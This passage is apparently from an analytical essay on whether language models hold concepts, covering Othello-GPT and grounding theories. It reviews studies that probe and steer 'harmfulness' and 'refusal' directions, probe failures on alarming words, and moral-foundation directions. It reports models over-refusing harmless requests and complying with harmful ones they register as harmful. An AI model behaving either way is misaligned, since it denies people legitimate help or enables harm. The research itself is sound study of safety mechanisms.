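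Smaller edits that test more exact predictions are also more convincing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a model that has just read "these". If researchers change the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to predict "apple" next and less likely to predict "apples".

The fifth condition raises a different difficulty. Claude 3 Sonnet was wrong to call itself a bridge, but nothing in a list of numbers makes one use of a feature correct and another mistaken. Whether the feature itself was in error depends on its function, which requires an explanation of how a feature could have a function at all.

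### The compressor objection

A sceptic can accept all the correlations and deny that they amount to much. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a token that the model gave a probability of p, so a token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a token with a probability of 1/16 costs four. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. The efficient way to predict text about the world is to use internal variables that vary with what the text is about:

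P(text) = Σ P(z) × P(text | z), summed over all values of z

Here z might be which bridge a passage describes. Knowing z makes many details of the passage easier to predict. Any sufficiently good compressor will therefore contain something that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, but it seems odd to say that a compressor has concepts.

Part of the oddity comes from thinking of ordinary file compression, which mostly works by finding repeated strings and contains nothing that corresponds to a bridge. The objection concerns a much better compressor. People who raise it concede that if good prediction requires variables that track what a text is about, then "it only predicts the next word" is no reason to think that a model represents only words.

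Beckmann and Queloz reply that a representation must do more than correlate with what it represents. They compare the jet streams in a climate model. The program may have no variable for a jet stream, yet a classifier with the right background knowledge could find one in its numbers. Nobody would therefore say that the climate model represents jet streams. Causal tests can distinguish such by-products from the parts of a model that affect its output. These tests can show that a language model uses a particular state to produce its output, but not that the model is more than a very good compressor, because the useful variables in a compressor also affect its output.

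### Othello-GPT

The most influential experiment in this debate used a much smaller system. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a model based on GPT-2, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move flips all the opposing discs it traps in a line, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square. The model had never seen a board or the rules, but it still produced legal moves. It did so even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had excluded from its training, as a quarter of all possible games do.

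The researchers trained probes to predict what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's hidden states. Linear probes, like the one described earlier for harm, did badly. More powerful probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but this didn't settle whether the model itself represented the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe could learn from the hidden states which moves the model had been given, and a powerful enough probe might then compute the board from those moves.

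Nanda and colleagues found that the model tracks which discs are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than which are black and white, as the earlier researchers had assumed. Linear probes for these properties recovered the state of the board almost perfectly. Both teams also edited the hidden states to flip or erase a disc, and the model then offered moves that were legal only on the altered board. This result meets the fourth condition better than the bridge feature does, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should change, and producing legal moves is the task the model has to succeed at.

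Later work has complicated the result. Near the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board and more on rules of thumb. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it uses many narrow rules, including one that updates certain squares only when someone plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Othello is also a closed world in which every square has one of three states. The experiment refutes the claim that a system trained to continue sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which. But it doesn't show that a chatbot can track, across a long case file, which adults have been alone with a child.

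### Meaning as a role in inference

Even if a state affects what a model does, we can ask what makes it a state about bridges or about neglect. Functional role semantics, a family of theories from the 1970s and 1980s, holds that a state gets its content from what causes it and what it causes. For example, someone who has the concept of a bachelor readily infers "unmarried" and "man" from "bachelor". On this view, two links are enough for a model to have a state for neglect: descriptions of unfed or unsupervised children cause the state, and the state leads to further states for danger and for the parents' duties.

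The theory suits language models because their weights contain links of this kind. For example, an active feature for cats can activate features for mammals and fur. Freire and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They think that the patterns of inference in language models don't resemble the processing the theory describes, and that the theory also relies on representations of the world that exist before language. Researchers can test the first objection by tracing how a model gets from one feature to another. The second is harder to answer because it brings back the question of how anything in a model connects with the world.

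The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière pursue this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A network of links can be coherent and still fit more than one world. If we swapped east and west throughout a network, along with sunrise and sunset and everything else that depends on them, all its internal links would still hold. Something outside the network therefore has to determine which direction is east.

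They have the same reservation about evidence that the relations between words in a model mirror relations in the world. In one experiment, GPT-3 was given a few colour names with their numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for related colours it hadn't been shown. The model had evidently learned something about how colours resemble one another. But it is easy to find some mapping between any two collections of things, so a similar structure can't by itself make one collection about the other. Words such as "and" and "or" may be an exception because their meaning, unlike that of "child", consists entirely of their role in inference.

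### How training could set a standard of error

Mollo and Millière propose two requirements for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. A cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error, regardless of how anyone interprets it, because it has failed to perform the function it was selected for.

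Language models get their information second-hand, from text by people who live in the world. Mollo and Millière think this is good enough, because people rely on second-hand information too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because we learned of it, directly or through others, from people who have.

The selection requirement is harder to meet. Predicting the next token is a task about text, and a model can succeed at it whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training. If raters prefer true answers to false ones, a model's success depends partly on the facts, and training strengthens the states that help it get the facts right. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, they said more tentatively that prediction alone might sometimes be enough, most plausibly in constrained domains such as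 board games. Beckmann and Queloz treat training in general as the right kind of selection, but if a model acquired the Golden Gate feature by predicting text, the feature's function might only be to help it predict text about the bridge.

The function of a model's state for "abuse" depends largely on what the raters rewarded. If they marked down answers that would help an abuser but approved of answers that helped survivors describe what had happened to them, training would favour a state that distinguishes helping an abuser from talking about abuse. If they marked down every answer that mentioned abuse, training would favour a state that tracks the topic. When a survivor's testimony activated that state, it would be doing what training had selected it to do. Two companies could therefore train models whose features look alike to a researcher but have different functions.

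On this theory, Harnad's remedy of connecting words to the senses is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. The network would have rich links between the word "bruise" and the sight of bruises, but it would still be predicting data that people had produced, with no more direct contact with the world than a language model has. The theory's test is whether training selected a network's states for information that guides successful behaviour. Some recent robots may meet this test, because their training rewards actions that have the right effects.

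Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the problem concerns a direct link between representations and things in the world, but considers it unsolved. Some critics reject the whole approach. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated causal chain makes no difference in principle. Another commenter added that engineers also select the internal states of simple automatic controllers because those states guide successful behaviour.

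Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, since they claim only that a model's states can be about things and deny that this entails a mind or any understanding of language. But the objections do show that the theory's two requirements are weak, because a state that met both but led to no inferences would be more like a gauge than a concept. A good case that a model has a concept of abuse would therefore need both the history Mollo and Millière describe and the inferential links that functional role semantics requires.

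### A mixture of mechanisms

None of this shows that language models understand things in general. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which rote memory, shallow rules and concept-like states often operate on the same problem at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one process estimates the total at roughly 92 while others compute its final digit. Combining their results gives the correct answer, 95.

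Merullo and colleagues distinguished the parts of a model that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the more specialised parts suppressed word-for-word recitation and the ability to answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text supplied in the prompt. A model may therefore use different mechanisms to recite a definition of child abuse than to apply that definition to a new case.

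Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of simple arguments, but associations with the subject matter can outweigh it. The models are more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one, with absurd premises, that some apples are institutions. The plausibility of a conclusion also sways people, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can notice a shortcut and override it with a more general explanation, whereas the mechanisms in a language model seem to have little central control. Reasoning models, which check and correct their own written steps, may narrow that difference.

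If the mixture view is right, the question "Does this model have the concept of abuse?" is too broad. A model might recognise a beating through a concept-like state but judge neglect by words associated with poverty. Another model might have concept-like states for both and still misread a doctor's report, because the vocabulary of injury influenced its answer more than those states did. Both models could do equally well on familiar questions, so researchers need to find out which internal states produced the answers.

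## Whether models register harm or only the words that go with it

Child abuse is one kind of harm, so it helps to know first whether models have an internal state for harm in general. Two 2025 studies looked for one in similar models with similar tools and reached opposite conclusions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, concluded that chatbots represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their decision to refuse it. Wang and colleagues concluded that probes for malicious requests mostly detect phrasing and alarming words.

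### Judging and refusing

Earlier research had found a direction in models' hidden states that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harm. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption on three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They read the hidden states at two token positions. The first is the last token of the user's request. Chat software then adds a few marker tokens to show that the assistant speaks next, and the second position is the last of these. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the whole request through attention, but the model is about to write its answer only at the second.

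Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers looked at harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. For each one, they checked whether the model's hidden state was closer to the average for harmful requests it had refused or to the average for harmless requests it had answered. At the end of the request, the hidden states mostly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still tended to be closer to the harmful average. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused.

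The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction at each layer as a difference of means:

v_harm = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

Both averages for the harmfulness direction come from the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the average state for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, with both taken at the end of the template. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. On Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of roughly 84 degrees. For comparison, the hidden states of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests −0.14.

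The low average hides some variation between layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families and extended the analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the two directions are closely aligned halfway through the network and separate only in the late layers.

Steering a model with either direction can make it refuse harmless requests. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to Llama 3, it refused up to 94% of these requests, and with the refusal direction it refused up to 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Counting refusals therefore can't show what each direction represents.

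The researchers therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite answers. They told the model what a user wanted and asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that merely triggers refusal should push it towards "No". With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction made the models start to answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

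Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the final markers, so the comparison was not quite even. They did this because adding the refusal direction to the request alone had almost no effect. That weak effect is itself a difference between the directions, since one changes how the model assesses the request and the other mainly changes the reply it is about to give. But the persistent "No" may be partly due to where the researchers applied the refusal direction.

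Other work from 2026 also distinguishes judging a request harmful from refusing it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. If every model refused whatever it judged harmful, and models differed only in how cautious they were, the more cautious ones would refuse more harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks after losing most of their capacity to produce harmful answers.

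However, a judgement that is separate from refusal could still be about words. If the harmfulness direction represented alarming vocabulary, and the model answered questions about harm by checking for such vocabulary, adding the direction would still produce "Certainly". Reply inversion is good evidence that a model uses this direction when it judges harm, but it doesn't show which properties of a request the direction represents.

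### Kinds of harm, including child abuse

To find out whether models distinguish kinds of harm, Zhao and colleagues used CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024). The questions are divided equally into eleven categories, including child abuse. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal direction. Qwen2 therefore seems to represent different harms differently but refuse them in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss child abuse separately.

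They take the differences between categories as a sign that models may have a fine-grained understanding of risk. But the categories also differ in vocabulary. CATQA's questions about ethnic hatred share few words with its questions about tax planning, so directions that tracked only words would also differ between categories.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for some of this and do report a result for child abuse. For each CATQA category they put together 100 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, closely matched in topic and sentence form. If both requests in a pair are about children, subtracting one average from the other should largely cancel out the topic. The researchers then removed whatever the category's direction had in common with a direction for harm in general:

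category residual = v_category − (v_category · u) u

Here u is the general harm direction scaled to length one, and the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that gives a probe's score. If u were (1, 0) and the direction for child abuse were (4, 3), the residual would be (4, 3) − 4 × (1, 0) = (0, 3).

They added each residual to harmless everyday instructions in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then asked the models Zhao and colleagues' question about harm. A residual that held only subject matter should leave the answer at "No", since the subject of children, for example, is not itself harmful. The residuals for hate and for adult content did most to change the answer to "Certainly". Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects in the same direction, and the other five had little or no effect. The categories ranked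 in nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

This suggests that the models' representation of harm includes something specific to child abuse. The evidence is limited, though. Matched requests still differ in the few words that make one of them harmful. Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model had refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, which left out the cases where its judgement was most doubtful. The child-abuse set also combines neglect with physical, emotional and sexual abuse and online predation, so the result doesn't show whether a model handles neglect as well as it handles assault.

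The study also gives an example of judging without refusing. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused the model to refuse only 1% of harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but caused the model to refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions.

### The word-cue explanation

Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier probes scored well because the tests were easy. They trained probes on seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to distinguish between a collection of malicious requests and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new requests from the same two collections, but detected between 0 and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of malicious requests not used in training.

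The probes did no better on larger models. The score of 0% came from a probe on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and probes trained on the same data detected 0.5% of HarmBench on a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.5% on one with 72 billion. They did worse than random guessing, which would have detected about half, because they labelled almost everything in HarmBench harmless.

The researchers then showed that simple classifiers could sort the familiar data without a language model. These classifiers counted words and short word sequences, and scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have reached their scores by relying on words, though this doesn't prove that they did. Probes also scored 94% to 98% on familiar data when given hidden states from the first layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine the words of a request.

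*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a similar result for a simple classifier that sorts harmful requests into ten categories of harm. The classifier's average AUC was 0.903 after the first layer and rose only to 0.937 deeper in the network. (AUC is the chance that a random request from a category ranks above a random request from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5.) Most of the information needed for the sorting was therefore available after the first layer, as one would expect if much of the sorting depended on vocabulary.

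Wang and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from malicious requests that they had GPT-4o rewrite to be harmless, with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 8% and 37% of the rewrites correctly, labelling the rest malicious. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites so that they no longer had the form of the malicious requests, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was as harmless as before, so the probes must have been responding largely to the requests' form.

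Some of the rewrites were odd, however. The instructions for GPT-4o were to use harmless words that resembled the originals, and they included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A careful human reader might take that for a misspelling. This could explain some of the false alarms, but probably not most.

The word-cue explanation also applies to more recent high benchmark scores. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections. It concludes that information about safety is already present in linearly separable form, meaning that a flat boundary can separate safe from unsafe content. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a single hidden state of that model needs only about four thousand, so the larger probes could have learned much of the distinction themselves.

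*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) covers seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its probes were trained on four collections and did almost equally well whether the training examples used a fixed template or were the model's own messages. The paper infers that the probes had learned the concept of harmfulness, not the formatting. The result is a reasonable argument that they hadn't learned formatting, but a probe that detected only alarming words would also pass this test, because such words can appear in either kind of example.

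### Opposite results on XSTest

Both 2025 studies used XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built to catch chatbots that refuse too much. It has 250 harmless questions, many with alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) quotes one example, "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Others concern historical events, definitions or fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 harmful questions that use the same alarming words.

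Wang and colleagues' probes labelled 40% to 80% of the harmless questions as malicious. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that measures whether a request lies closer to harmful or to harmless reference requests, averaged over all layers. It correctly classified 78.5% of the harmless questions on Llama 3, 91.6% on Qwen2 and 100% on Llama 2. Their sample was also harder, because it included only questions that the model had wrongly refused.

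The studies examined different parts of the model, which may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues read the end of the request, while Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token at the last layer. If that token belonged to the chat template, Wang and colleagues' probes were reading where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. That could explain their errors on XSTest, which consists of questions that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake. But position can't be the main reason the probes failed more generally, because they did about as badly on unfamiliar malicious requests when they read the first or middle layer, or base models.

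The choice of harmless examples probably matters more. Wang and colleagues trained their probes with everyday instructions as the harmless examples. These seldom contain words like "kill", so such a word was a reliable sign of malice in the training data. Zhao and colleagues' harmless references included other XSTest questions that the model had answered. Alarming words therefore appeared in both the harmful and the harmless examples, and the detector had examples of the type of question it would be tested on.

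This was a sensible way to stop the detector from relying on alarming words, but it introduced another possible shortcut. The harmless references included XSTest questions and the harmful ones came from other collections, so a detector that had only learned to recognise the style of XSTest would also have done well.

Its results on harmful requests are less impressive. Zhao and colleagues tested it on requests that the models had accepted but should have refused. These requests matter most for the claim that a model can register harm and answer anyway.

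| Model | Harmless questions it had refused | Harmful requests it had accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% | 73.1% |

The figures show the detector's accuracy, which would average 50% if it labeled every request harmless. The detector was excellent on Llama 2, but on the two newer models it missed more than 40% of the harmful requests. Some of its high score on XSTest may therefore come from labeling doubtful requests harmless.

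The detector did worse still on unfamiliar data. A test collection that OpenAI assembled for content moderation includes a category for sexual content involving minors. The detector recognised 84.7% of these texts on Llama 2, but 27.1% on Llama 3 and 20.0% on Qwen2. The figures rose to 100%, 96.4% and 94.1% after the researchers added a few harmful examples from the same collection to the references.

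The hidden states evidently contained information that could identify these texts, but a general harmfulness direction drawn from other requests often missed it. The improvement is hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this collection, and a detector that had learned the collection's style would also flag more of its texts. Llama 2's better initial score may partly come from a tendency to flag too much. With Llama 2, the detector correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, another collection it had not seen.

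### Comparing hidden states with words

Tsatsos, an independent researcher, trained probes and word-based classifiers on the same XSTest questions and tested both on questions with different alarming words. Neither earlier study had made this comparison. He used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Given one harmful and one harmless question, the probes ranked the harmful one higher about nine times in ten (AUC 0.88 to 0.93), and the best text-only classifier did so about seven times in ten (AUC 0.73). Wang and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for these probes, which were trained on data where alarming words did not help distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

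However, much of the advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a collection by other researchers that includes harmless requests written to sound harmful. There the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, but no more than 3% of everyday instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from a moderation process, so some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. Still, Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

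His results fall between those of the two 2025 studies. Hidden states contain some information about harm that word counts miss, but probes don't separate it well from the signs that usually accompany harm. Because he used base models, some of this information probably comes from learning to predict text rather than from training to refuse, as we would expect if models form concepts.

### What a failed probe can show

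Tsatsos's study also shows that a fixed cutoff can make a probe look worse than it is. When he set the cutoff so that the probes caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions, they caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench. They still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more often than not, but their scores were lower overall on OR-Bench, so the cutoff was too high. Wang and colleagues also used fixed cutoffs, which may account for some of their near-zero results.

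A probe can fail even on a model that registers harm perfectly. Suppose a model's hidden states hold two numbers. The first is always 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 10 for requests phrased like typical malicious requests and 0 for others. If all the harmful requests in the probe's training data have that phrasing and none of the harmless ones do, the averages are (4, 10) and (0, 0), and the direction between them is (4, 10). A typical harmful request scores 4 × 4 + 10 × 10 = 116 and a typical harmless one scores 0, so the dividing line is halfway between, at 58.

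| New request | Hidden state | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, typical malicious phrasing | (0, 10) | 100 | Malicious |
| Harmful, other phrasing | (4, 0) | 16 | Harmless |

Wang and colleagues found these two failures on the harmless rewrites and on HarmBench. In this example they come from the probe's training data rather than the model, because phrasing produces the bigger difference in that data and the probe therefore gives it more weight. If the training data were matched, so that the harmless requests had the malicious phrasing as well, the harmless average would be (0, 10), the direction would be (4, 0), and the probe would label both new requests correctly.

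Wang and colleagues think the models do understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. But the requests came from HarmBench, AdvBench (another collection of malicious requests) and two collections of everyday instructions, and word counts could probably separate the malicious requests from the everyday ones too. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites and the XSTest questions would have been more informative, but Wang and colleagues report no such results.

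Even a successful probe can't show that the model uses the information, so Zhao and colleagues' steering results still matter even though their detector performed poorly on new data.

### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies, beginning with sentences in which harm and alarming words vary independently. For child abuse, they could look like this:

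| | No alarming words | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | A mother throws away her son's dinner whenever he cries. | A father beats his son for crying. |
| No abuse | A mother throws away her son's dinner when it has gone off. | A father beats his son at chess. |

With equal numbers of all four types, a detector for alarming words would score 50%. Researchers would have to write many such sets, so that no single word or type of phrasing predicted the answer. They would train the probe on some kinds of abuse and test it on another. They would judge it by how well it ranks the sentences instead of by a fixed cutoff.

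The probe should also be compared with a stronger baseline than word counts. A word-count classifier trained on examples containing "beat" but not "thrash" cannot treat the two words as similar, so a probe may outperform it simply because the language model has a better vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a stronger baseline, though it tests which capabilities a request calls for rather than harm. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on two models were fully right for 60% and 62%. A word-count classifier was fully right for 39%, and a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which place sentences with similar meanings close together, for 37%. On ordinary requests the gap was much smaller, with 93% to 94% for the probes and 83% to 86% for the other classifiers. A similar pattern for harm would be strong evidence that hidden states contain more than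 word cues.

The final step would test whether the model uses this information. Using only the harmless sentences, researchers could calculate a direction for alarm by taking the average state for cases like the chess games and subtracting the average for cases like the dinners that have gone off. They could then remove this direction from the harmfulness direction, as Park and colleagues removed general harm from each category, and repeat the reply-inversion test with what was left. If the remainder no longer changed the model's answers, Zhao and colleagues' direction would mainly represent alarming words. If it still produced "Certainly", and random directions of the same size did not, the word-cue explanation would be wrong for that model.

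The model should also start to draw conclusions that follow from abuse, for example that the boy is in danger or that a teacher should report what he says. A state that changed only the answer to a question about harm might merely label the text as harmful. Neglect would be the best category to keep out of the training data, because descriptions of it often contain no alarming words. Researchers could run the experiment on any model whose hidden states they can read, including open models with 70 billion parameters or more, but only the companies could run it on their closed commercial models.

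## Whether models have moral concepts and a general notion of wrongdoing

Harm is different from wrongdoing. An earthquake can harm thousands of people even though nobody has done anything wrong, and a nurse who reads a patient's diary wrongs him even if he never finds out. A model could therefore have an internal state for harm, like the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found, without having any moral concepts. Some researchers look for moral concepts by checking whether hidden states distinguish cruelty from other moral offences and from bad manners. Others train a model to behave badly in one narrow area and then test how it behaves in other areas.

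### Five kinds of moral concern

Patrick Schramowski and colleagues did early work of this kind on BERT and related models. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), they reported that these models contain a "moral direction" that reflects people's norms about what is right and wrong to do. But people tend to describe good deeds in pleasant words and bad ones in unpleasant words, so such a direction might only track tone.

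In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for finer moral distinctions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into five kinds: care (violated by cruelty), fairness (by cheating), loyalty (by betrayal), authority (by defiance) and sanctity (by degradation). Some psychologists reject this division and think all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. The researchers examined seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the post-trained version of each, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

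The researchers assembled a little over 200 one-sentence descriptions of violations for each foundation. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them, in the style of an existing set from psychology, and human experts reviewed them. One description is of a teenager laughing at a stranger who is struggling with groceries. Another set of similar size described breaches of convention, which are odd or impolite but not immoral. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for these breaches from the average for violations of care to get a direction for care, and did the same for the other four foundations.

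If the researchers had compared cruelty with ordinary behaviour instead, the direction might have represented anything that people find strange or disapprove of. They also measured the sentences' tone on a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The loyalty sentences averaged +0.21, the authority sentences −0.19 and the breaches of convention +0.01, so the five directions can't all represent unpleasantness.

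The test used Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation they express. The models received only the text. The researchers scored each post's hidden state against a direction, as a probe would, and measured how far apart the scores of the labelled posts and the comparison posts were:

standardised distance = W₁ / σ

W₁ is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, and σ is the typical spread within a group. If the care posts average 5, the comparison posts average 4, and both groups have the same shape and a spread of 2, the distance is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

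For all 35 pairings of a base model with a foundation, posts from the foundation were separable from comparison posts, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). These distances are modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a random post from the foundation outscores a random comparison post about 55% of the time at a distance of 0.16 and about 69% of the time at 0.71. Tsatsos's probes ranked harmful questions above harmless ones about 90% of the time, but his training and test questions came from the same collection. Yu and colleagues' test was harder because their directions had to carry over from tidy single sentences to forum posts.

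The count of 35 out of 35 is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the researchers took each distance from the layer where it was largest, and they considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher, as predicted. With dozens of layers to choose from, they were very likely to find a positive figure. Second, they describe the comparison posts sometimes as posts about social norms and sometimes as non-moral posts. If the posts were non-moral, the researchers controlled for convention when they built the directions but not when they tested them, so a direction could have passed by detecting that people were arguing about right and wrong.

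The directions were also unstable in some models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled posts scored lower than the comparison posts in 33% of the layers, averaged over the five foundations. Post-training reduced this share to 4%, and in the larger Llama model it reduced the share from 25% to 3%.

### Why base models matter

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests might teach it only a list of forbidden subjects. Base models haven't had that training, so any moral distinctions in their hidden states should come from learning to predict text. Yu and colleagues conclude that they do, and think post-training alters this existing moral structure in ways that differ between model families. Post-training increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the distance for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but reduced all five distances in Qwen2.5 7B.

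However, developers don't always keep the two stages apart. Orgad and colleagues found that base models from the Qwen family already refused some requests, which suggests that they had received at least some chatbot-style training. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest average distance of the base models in Yu and colleagues' study, so the strongest figures may not come purely from predicting text. The Llama and Mistral base models also separated all five foundations, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Qwen alone.

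What the models learned also doesn't match the theory very well. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27. In 12 of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory pairs it with care. Care and sanctity mostly remained distinct. The overlap between loyalty and authority matters for child abuse because an abuser often both hurts a child and exploits the child's trust. A model that barely distinguishes betrayal from disobedience may recognize the suffering but explain the betrayal poorly.

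Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features in four of the models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, some features related to care were for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. The base version had a feature for early childhood development and the care of children. But the features related to authority included one for mentions of governments and national leaders and others for the founding of institutions, which are topics rather than moral concepts. A feature that activates on news about a president doesn't show that the model has a concept of legitimate authority. Some of the separation on Reddit may likewise come from what people were discussing, not from how they judged it.

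### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To find out whether the models use these directions, the researchers steered them while they answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. They did this by adding or subtracting each direction at up to 20% of the typical size of a hidden state. Each item asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers scored it by averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of having the model write an answer. For example, a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4 scores 3.6.

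The researchers tested five moral foundations in each of 14 models. In 68 of the 70 cases, the score for a foundation rose when they added its direction and fell when they subtracted it, in nearly a straight line. The two exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained Qwen3 model. Steering at these strengths barely affected general ability in the 11 models they checked, where accuracy on a broad test of knowledge never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points.

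The changes were often small. The slopes reported for Llama 3.1 8B imply that the strongest steering raised a score by about 0.28 points in the post-trained model and 0.08 in the base model. For Mistral 7B, the figures are 0.52 and 0.03. The researchers again chose the most responsive layer for each case, so 68 out of 70 means nearly every direction worked at some layer. Steering with random directions, and choosing the layer in the same way, would show how many successes to expect by chance.

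Their count is also weak because, for each direction, it covered only the items for the matching foundation. A direction that made a model agree more with everything would therefore have passed for all five. A further experiment partly addresses this. The researchers calculated a direction that runs from authority to care and used it to steer the models as the models answered a different questionnaire, about values such as tradition and benevolence. They adjusted the questionnaire scores to remove any general tendency to give high ratings. The answers moved in the direction that psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases, compared with about 42 expected by chance. But the cases overlap, because two of the six outcomes are averages that include some of the others. On a question about the model's political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted.

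Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language". A sceptic could accept all their results and still disagree, because psychologists and their readers have written a great deal about how caring or traditional people answer such questions, and a model could have learned from this which opinions go together. The direction for care would then be a direction for talking like someone who values care, and steering with it would change the answers just as the researchers observed. To answer this objection, researchers would have to steer a model while it judges new cases in which one fact makes the difference between cruelty and kindness, and show that the direction affects the verdict only where that fact is relevant.

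### A feature for harmful requests in general

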